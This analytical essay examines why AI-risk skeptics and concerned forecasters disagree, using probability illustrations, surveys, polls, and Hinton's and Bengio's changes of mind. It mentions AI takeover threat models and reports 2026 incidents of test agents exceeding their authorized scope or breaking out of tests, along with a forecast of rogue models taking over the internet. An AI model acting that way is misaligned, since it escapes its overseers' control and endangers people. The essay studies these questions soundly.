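Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned side started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. To them, the extraordinary claim was that people would survive alongside something much smarter.

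Different starting points alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose Bob reasons that humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of extinction in the next one is around 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. Alice compares humanity with animals that met a more intelligent species and supposes that half of them died out, so she starts at 50%. Both have drawn on historical records without yet considering anything specific to AI.

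Someone unsure which comparison to use should end up between them. If she gives Alice's a weight of only 10%, her estimate is

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.05% = 5%

To stay as low as 0.12%, she would have to give it a weight of about one in 700. One concerned participant similarly wrote in the survey that competing comparisons should at least cast doubt on very confident starting points. A skeptic could bring the argument back to timing by answering that the comparison with other species applies only once AI has surpassed humans in every important way, and that this won't happen before 2100.

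The comparison itself can also be disputed. Blake, one of the skeptics, pointed out that no society has ever tried to hunt down every last cockroach. The concerned participants argued that an AI might cause human extinction as a side effect of using up Earth's resources to reach its goal. Evidence can shift people's priors a little. One concerned participant had lowered their estimate after learning more about how often species died out when humans arrived. But people who start from different historical records have different priors, and may still disagree even if they share everything they know.

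### Arguments with several steps

Skeptics also distrusted the form of the argument for AI catastrophe. Three of them named the number of steps as their main disagreement with the concerned. Suppose extinction requires five things: developers build a superintelligent AI, it acquires goals that conflict with human survival, nobody stops it in time, it gains the means to kill everyone, and it uses them. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance may feel that the case is strong, but

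0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

so the chance of extinction by this route is only 33%.

Teshi, a concerned participant, replied that survival also requires several steps. Developers may have to solve alignment, governments to coordinate, and every company to be careful. If survival needs five successes and each has an 80% chance, humanity has a 33% chance of surviving and a 67% chance of catastrophe. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so it can't show which outcome people should treat as the default.

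There may also be more than one route to the same end. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.67² = 55%

The steps may also be correlated. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful, and each step has a 95% chance of happening in a careless world and a 65% chance in a careful one. Each step still has an average chance of 80%, and multiplying that across five steps gives 33%. But the chance of all five is 77% in the careless world and 12% in the careful one, which averages to 44%. Multiplying gives the right answer only if the probability for each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

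Long arguments also help to explain why so much discussion moves people so little. If Alice and Bob both accept the five steps, and Alice gives each one 72% while Bob gives each one 26%, she ends up near 20% and he ends up at 0.12%, like the two groups in the collaboration. If she persuades him completely about one step, his estimate rises only to 0.33%. After conceding three of the five, he would be at 2.5%. (The participants didn't divide their estimates this way, so the figures only illustrate how the effect works.)

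Readers of the institute's post disagreed about why the concerned rely on long, complicated arguments about the future. One suggested that they have no choice, because nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone. Skeptics can point to that record, while the concerned must explain why the future will be different. Another reader agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned, because such arguments are usually wrong. A third asked whether the concerned trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they like. The collaboration covered only AI, so its results can't show whether they do.

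### Who has the burden of proof

Some of the concerned think that skeptics are asking for the wrong standard of proof. In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He compares this to an emergency room, which treats many patients for heart attacks they aren't having because missing a real one is so much worse. Showing that the danger from AI should be taken seriously therefore takes much less than dismissing it, which requires showing that it is extremely improbable.

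Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a better standard, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. The median skeptic's 0.12% is 12,000 times that rate. The comparison is crude because a flight lasts a few hours and the skeptics' figure covers most of a century, but no adjustment for that would bring 0.12% close to the aviation standard.

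One objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a vast disaster with a tiny probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price agrees that it is a reasonable worry in general and that people have to rely on experts to decide which dangers are credible. He doesn't think the worry applies to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

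Many skeptics in the collaboration would agree with much of this. One of them, Gus, wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." But Price's principle is about what to do, and accepting it doesn't give anyone a reason to raise their estimate. Alice and Bob could agree that AI risk deserves serious attention and still put it at 20% and 0.12%.

That difference can matter once precautions become expensive. A precaution is worth its cost if

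chance of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss > cost

Even a small chance of catastrophe can be worth taking seriously, but that doesn't justify every precaution against it. Suppose a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and a precaution would cut the risk by a tenth but do as much harm as a million deaths. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.125%. Bob, who puts the chance at 0.12%, would narrowly reject it, while Alice would expect it to prevent 160 times as much harm as it does. Counting future generations would make the loss larger and lower the threshold.

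People may also be answering different questions when they argue about proof. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong it is that it won't. Suppose someone assigns 5% of the weight to evidence for catastrophe and 60% to evidence against it, and leaves 35% undecided. A skeptic who puts the burden of proof on those who are worried will look at the 5%, while a safety engineer will look at the 40% that hasn't been ruled out. Asking both questions would at least show whether two people disagree about the evidence or about what to do when it is missing.

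### What podcast guests disagree about

The collaboration involved only 22 people, so a larger body of argument is a useful comparison. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI risk. The models broke each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, then compared optimists with pessimists to find where their reasoning conflicted.

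The first version of *Why They Disagree* sorted premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. It concluded that causal premises were decisive in the dispute about existential risk, and found no significant disagreement about moral values. The revised version of September 2026 covers 493 episodes and separates forecasts from current facts. Its results for existential risk come from more than 7,000 pairs of conflicting arguments:

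| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions (the remainder) | 5.5% | 4.1% |

A root disagreement is one that would remain if the others were settled. Guests talked about current facts more than anything else, but they disagreed about causes and forecasts far more often than you would expect from how much they discussed them.

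LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether past success with countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt. Koçak and colleagues summarize the wider dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists think AI's makers can anticipate and control it, while pessimists think its abilities and failures will exceed what anyone can foresee. These views resemble the "tool" and "agent" beliefs in Field's survey.

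The guests' arguments only weakly support the complaint that people worried about AI rely on longer chains of reasoning. Across all the AI risks in the study, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47. If every premise had an 80% chance of being true and all were necessary, the extra premises would lower the chance that the conclusion is true from 30% to 27%. The structure of an argument may matter more. The models recorded Yampolskiy's argument as a single chain and LeCun's as three parallel routes to his conclusion, so a critic who refuted one of LeCun's routes would still face the other two.

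These figures may understate the role of values. About 42% of the premises about values were unstated, so the result depends on how well the models filled them in. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and neither had reservations about 196 of them, but they did not check the later sorting of disagreements. Guests may also give reasons in public that differ from the ones that persuaded them. But the method can find disputes about values, which accounted for about a third of the disagreements in the guests' arguments about AI companions.

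Koçak and colleagues think that disagreements about causes and forecasts can narrow as people run tests and collect evidence. That seems right in principle, but the most important causal claims are about systems nobody has built. This may be why the best shared crux in the collaboration was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

### Waiting for one's own side to move

For each side in the collaboration, the most informative question was whether its own peers would change their minds. If the median superforecaster came to give AI-caused extinction at least a 5% chance by 2030, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said that such a change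 would make no difference to them. Gus explained that these researchers thought very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure why he should follow them later.

Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations for this. People may conform to their group, or they may trust its members' judgment and assume that if those members have changed their minds, important new evidence must have appeared. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely but leave the question open.

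The size of the predicted changes somewhat supports the second reading. A skeptic who only wanted to fit in would move close to the group's new figure of 5%, not stop at 1%. A concerned participant who copied the researchers would roughly halve her estimate, but the median one expected to cut hers by three-quarters, perhaps because she would take the researchers' change of mind as a sign of a larger breakthrough. However, these are ten-minute guesses about the future, and few people would predict their own conformity.

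An experiment could test whether people follow their peers out of trust in their judgment or out of conformity. It would tell participants that their peers had changed their minds and show them the evidence responsible. Participants who trust their peers' judgment should care much less about their peers' opinions once they can examine the evidence themselves, while those who conform should still follow their peers.

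Disagreement can persist even without conformity if people trust only their own side. If skeptics learn mainly from other skeptics, evidence that first persuades an alignment researcher may take years to reach them, and vice versa. Many people also have no independent estimate to change. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* points out that most people lack the time to form their own view of when advanced AI will arrive. It asks them to say whose view they are repeating, and suggests doing the same for estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Two people who are each repeating someone else's estimate are unlikely to change their minds by debating each other.

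### Selection and interests

The collaboration also selected people who were hard to persuade. Its skeptics had already spent months in the 2022 tournament and still put the risk of extinction below 1%. Anyone the arguments had moved above that figure was ineligible. The result shows that argument rarely moves people who have already resisted it, and may understate its effect on everyone else.

Similar selection happens outside experiments. Safety research attracts people who already find the theoretical case for AI risk convincing, while superforecasters earned their title mainly on short-range questions. In one large comparison of forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days, and assuming that little will change usually works well over such a period. So each community has gathered people who trusted a certain kind of reasoning before they began arguing about AI.

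Personality might also contribute to the disagreement. The skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which the institute thinks could indicate conscientiousness. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. These explanations are little more than speculation, because there were only 22 participants and they may have had different amounts of free time.

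Good survey data on why members of these communities changed their priorities are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from individual accounts. Karnofsky's is one of the best documented. He credits new observations for his change of mind, but he also came to trust a small number of people. According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, he concluded that no academic field had real expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. This was a reasonable way to choose whom to listen to, but the people who had thought hardest about the danger were also likely to have found it plausible in the first place.

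Both sides have interests at stake. One reader of the institute's post observed that if the concerned are right, they may be among the most important people in history, which is an attractive thing to believe. The same reader thought superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. But a superforecaster's reputation depends on not being swept up in dramatic predictions. People who own shares in AI companies could also lose money if the public decided the technology was too dangerous to build. Critics have also accused the companies of exaggerating the danger. The *Nature* editorial that Price was replying to claimed that talk of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

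Someone's motive affects how much her opinion should count as evidence, though it doesn't show that she is wrong. Suppose a safety researcher whose job depends on the danger would call the risk high 90% of the time if it is high and 60% of the time if it is low. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If an employee with valuable shares would give the same warning 30% of the time if the risk is high and 5% of the time if it is low, his warning is stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 6.

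These calculations assume that the job influences the belief. Often the belief influences the choice of job instead, as when someone who already fears AI takes a job in safety, or someone who is not afraid of it takes a job building it. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to ask people for their estimates before they choose a career and again a few years later.

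## Events compared with arguments as causes of changed minds

Many people who follow the AI debate think that people change their minds when an AI system does something new, and seldom because of something they read. Karnofsky attributed his change of view mostly to new observations, and three participants in the adversarial collaboration became less worried because of the news. The best-known examples are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks who began warning about AI in 2023.

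### Hinton and the joke

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. According to Fortune (2024), he decided to sound the alarm after a chatbot accurately explained why a joke he had made up was funny. He had been telling people for years that AI would not be able to do this for a long time.

Hinton's other reason was closer to an argument. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* reports that he was struck by how much better neural networks are than humans at sharing information with each other. Copies of a digital network can pass on what they have learned directly, while people have to put it into sentences. This had been true for decades, but Hinton had always believed that the brain was better than the machines he was building, and the new models gave him a reason to think it mattered. TIME reports that in February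 2023 he concluded that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and just "not scaled up quite as big."

He mainly changed his mind about capability. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become smarter than people. He had expected this to take 30 to 50 years and now thought 5 to 20 more likely. To get from there to catastrophe, he also relied on safety researchers' long-standing argument that a system with almost any goal will find it useful to gain more control. The joke explains why he thought smarter machines were close, but it isn't evidence about what they would want.

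### Bengio and a book he had already read

Bengio's case is more informative because he had read the argument well before the event. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says he read and evaluated a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He understood Russell's argument that AI might not do what people intend, and it made him more aware of a possible existential risk. But he still believed AI research was on a good course. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, so the problem could wait.

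When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. He had argued in his papers that deliberate reasoning would need some missing ingredient. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in it, although the model was probably built on the same principles as earlier ones, with more computing power and data. He had also spent over two years on his own method, which might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

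Bengio credits a later talk by Hinton for the point that machines with human-level principles would automatically become superhuman, because computers exchange information much faster than people. (Speech carries about 39 bits a second.) He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. He says the models' behavior changed his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, and reading changed his view of what would happen once it did.

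It makes little sense to ask which of these persuaded him, because each needed the other. The chance of an AI catastrophe within 20 years is roughly the chance that human-level AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Suppose the new models raise the first number from 5% to 90%, and reading Russell raises the second from 2% to 30%. (These are invented figures, apart from the 90%, which is close to Bengio's.)

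| | Has not read the argument | Has read the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new models | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| After the new models | 1.8% | 27% |

Reading alone adds 1.4 percentage points to the estimate, which a busy researcher might not notice. The models alone add 1.7 points, and the two together add almost 27. Reading multiplies her estimate by 15, nearly as much as the models' factor of 18. But because she did the reading years earlier, the large jump came with the models, and she would probably say that they changed her mind.

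Bengio also gives a less flattering reason for his delay. To accept the danger, he had to question the value of his life's work, and he thinks people dismiss such ideas or look for comforting arguments. TIME reports that he took all winter and much of spring to adjust. By his account, he had known enough to worry in 2019, and after the new models appeared he could no longer use his best excuse, that the danger was far off. But he wrote this account in August 2023, after he had taken a public position, and like Karnofsky he may not remember exactly what moved him.

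Events alone cannot explain why others did not change their minds. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He saw the same models they did, yet he argued against Bengio in the Munk debate in June 2023.

### What moved on the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel can show how a group changes, since it asks many of the same people again. It has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. In its first survey, panelists gave the probability that AI would reach various levels of importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8, agriculture is at 9 and the rise of humans is at 10. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, and reports these average levels in the Forecasting Research Institute's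 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. Four months of paid persuasion in the 2022 tournament had left the two groups far apart on extinction. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% rose by more than a level, 11% fell by more than a level, and the rest stayed within one. The panelists both read about AI and watched it improve during those nine months, so the figures don't show which caused the changes.

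This question is also about AI's importance, and people can expect a technology to be both important and good. Superforecasters moved furthest toward thinking AI will be momentous, and they were also the most optimistic about it. Almost 70% of them expected its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

Timelines show a similar pattern. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI 14 years later than the median expert did. On the 2026 panel, the superforecasters' date for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definitions and participants differ, so the exact dates are not comparable, but superforecasters no longer appear to expect slower progress than experts. The institute's post reports no estimate of extinction risk, so it doesn't show whether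 superforecasters' views of the danger also changed.

There is a good reason to expect that they moved less. The median panelist in both groups put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Suppose one of them also gives a 5% chance of extinction if it comes:

0.8 × 5% = 4%

Even if new models made her certain that AGI was coming, her estimate would rise only to 5%. She might also raise the 5% if they led her to expect AGI sooner, because there would be less time to prepare. Otherwise, only evidence about how advanced AI behaves, or how people handle it, could change her estimate much after that.

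Forecasters who publish their timelines seem to revise them in both directions in response to events. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI forecasts to later dates during 2025, then to earlier dates in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. FutureSearch also says that most of the famous names in AI don't make specific predictions and rarely update the ones they make. This makes their changes of mind, which get the most attention, the hardest to track.

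### The public before and after the summer of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test acted outside their authorized scope, which is the kind of behavior that might move someone who already expects AGI. If such events persuade people, the public should have become more worried over the summer. The polls look dramatic at first:

| Date | Sample | Question | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
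| May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |

The first is the YouGov survey reported by SmarterArticles, the second comes from Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, and the third is a Politico poll described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Differences in wording are a much more likely explanation for most of the variation between them than real changes in opinion, which would mean that fear of extinction halved over the winter and more than doubled over the summer. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still call it a moderate risk, and only 37% in the September poll chose "significant" or "almost certain".

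The same mistake would make it look as if the events had reassured people. In October 2025, just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk. In Politico's poll, taken after the incidents, only 48% wanted a pause. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 9–16% in each country included AI.

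Questions that pollsters repeat word for word are more useful, though Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-running, comparable data on AI are rare. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has one of the better series. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached the public. It then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026, although the models improved greatly and the warnings continued. This looks like the effect of one large event, with very little change since. But the open letters and Hinton's interviews also came in 2023, so the arguments reached most people at the same time as the technology.

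Pew's latest survey came just before the summer's incidents. YouGov's polling on concern about AI ending the human race covers the incidents, but also many other events. MarketingProfs reports that 36% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in late 2024. YouGov (2025) found that the share rose between March and June 2025, a year before the incidents. Opinion of AI was also worsening on other measures before July 2026. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Because opinion was already moving, a higher number in September is weak evidence that the summer's incidents caused the increase.

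The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups had lived through the same three years of AI progress and incidents. If alarming events were enough to persuade people, conservatives should have shifted their views too, as supporters of both parties did in the op-ed experiments. A plausible explanation is that people took their cue from politicians. The Blaze reports that Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence in September, while President Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race.

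The difference is smaller in the Politico poll, where 72% of the left and 61% of the right saw at least a moderate risk. Some of these answers may express a general dislike of AI more than a judgment about extinction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* presents the poll mainly as a sign of how strong the negative feeling is. Many people also seem not to hold the belief strongly, since only 6% of voters in Jain's figures named AI as one of their top two issues.

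### Warnings about events

Few members of the public read incident reports, and most heard about the danger from somebody who interpreted it for them. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, as SmarterArticles describes. Evan Hubinger gave a public estimate of the risk a few days later. Politico conducted its poll that same week, about two months after the first incidents, so the results can't separate the effect of what the agents did from the effect of what insiders said.

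LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a poll in which almost one in four British adults said such warnings had led them to use AI less or, in fewer cases, to stop using it. Opinium, which ran the poll, thinks high-profile warnings from people in the industry are getting through to the public. But people are poor judges of why they changed, and the poll question named the warnings as the reason. Records of how much the same people used AI before and after September would be better evidence.

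Statements by company leaders are even harder to interpret. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down because the technology could outrun people's ability to control it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue models could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that, for safety reasons, his company would not go public in 2026. The Blaze adds that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk agreed it was time to pace development.

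None of this evidence includes a person's estimate of the risk from both before and after the summer. Musk had already signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so his agreement doesn't show that he changed his mind. Amodei's forecast has a date and can be checked, but it concerns a disaster far short of extinction. People can also call for caution without changing their estimate of the risk. Bengio recalls a 1939 dispute between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, when Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10%. Fermi thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

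Company leaders have interests, too. A firm near the front may gain if everyone slows down together, and a warning about a product also advertises its power. In a May poll, 78% of Americans said that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power (CBS News, 2026), so many listeners probably discounted the September statements. Delaying a stock-market listing is more convincing than a blog post because it is costly, although companies postpone listings for many reasons. Coxon's resignation was also costly, and it shows that he was worried, but it doesn't show that the summer's events were the reason.

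### Skeptics who did not move

Some skeptics accepted what had happened but didn't change their risk estimates. McAfee, for example, conceded points about OpenAI's agents and the speed of AI progress but kept his estimate at approximately zero, so it can't have depended on either.

How much such an incident should move a skeptic depends on why she is skeptical. One skeptic might think AI is a tool with no drives of its own. Before the incident, she might have put the chance of agents breaking out of a test at 10% if she is right and 60% if AI is dangerous. The incident then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises her estimate that AI is dangerous from 0.1% to 0.6%. Another skeptic might expect AI to misbehave often but think people will catch and fix the failures, as LeCun has argued along similar lines. If she had put the chance of the same incident at 80% if AI is safe and 90% if it is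 dangerous, the ratio is about 1.1 and her estimate hardly changes.

Both responses are reasonable, but after an incident the first skeptic can adopt the second one's reasons and say she expected it all along. Only a forecast written down beforehand would expose this, and the 2023 collaboration collected some. The median skeptic said she would raise her estimate from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers found that leading models could survive on their own in the wild. An agent that exceeds its scope during a test would not meet that condition by itself.

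Her forecast also suggests that an observer would see little change even if testers did reach that conclusion. A skeptic who updated exactly as she had forecast would multiply her odds by ten, yet still tell an interviewer that extinction was very unlikely. She would look like someone no evidence could move. To detect such a change, researchers would need to ask the collaboration's participants for their current probabilities rather than rely on their public statements.

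### Whether earlier writing prepared people

Defenders of long arguments can say that years of essays about instrumental convergence slowly taught people what to look for, so that when an agent broke out of its test, they saw a sign of lost control where they might otherwise have seen a software fault. Bengio's experience fits this view well, because he went back to a literature he already knew about. Hinton's does too, because the argument he used about control was much older than the models that alarmed him.

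Other evidence fits less well. Americans' concern about AI in daily life rose 14 points in 2023, though most of them had presumably never read an essay on alignment. LeCun has heard the arguments as often as almost anyone, so preparation is clearly not enough. A simpler explanation for some of the pattern is that people who had read about AI risk and responded strongly to the incidents may already have been anxious about AI, which would account for both the reading and the response.

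Random assignment would rule that out. Researchers could give half of a large group an essay on AI risk and the other half an essay on something else, record everyone's estimates, and ask again after the next major incident or model release. If the essay on AI risk prepared its readers, their estimates should rise more than the other group's. Alexander's 2016 experiment already assigned thousands of people to essays by birth date, and its participants could answer again, although readers of the placebo essay have had ten years to hear the arguments elsewhere. Gates's interviews also took place months before ChatGPT came out, so the researchers interviewed could be compared with similar conference authors whom Gates never invited. That comparison would be less reliable, because fewer than 5% of authors agreed to take part.

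Researchers would need to choose between measuring changes in percentage points and measuring them as ratios before they looked at the answers. In the table of invented figures above, the new models add 25.5 percentage points to the estimate of someone who has read the argument and 1.7 to that of someone who has not, yet they multiply both estimates by exactly 18. The change in points makes it look as if the argument prepared the reader to respond more strongly to the event, but as a ratio the event affected both people equally, and the reader ended up higher only because she started higher.
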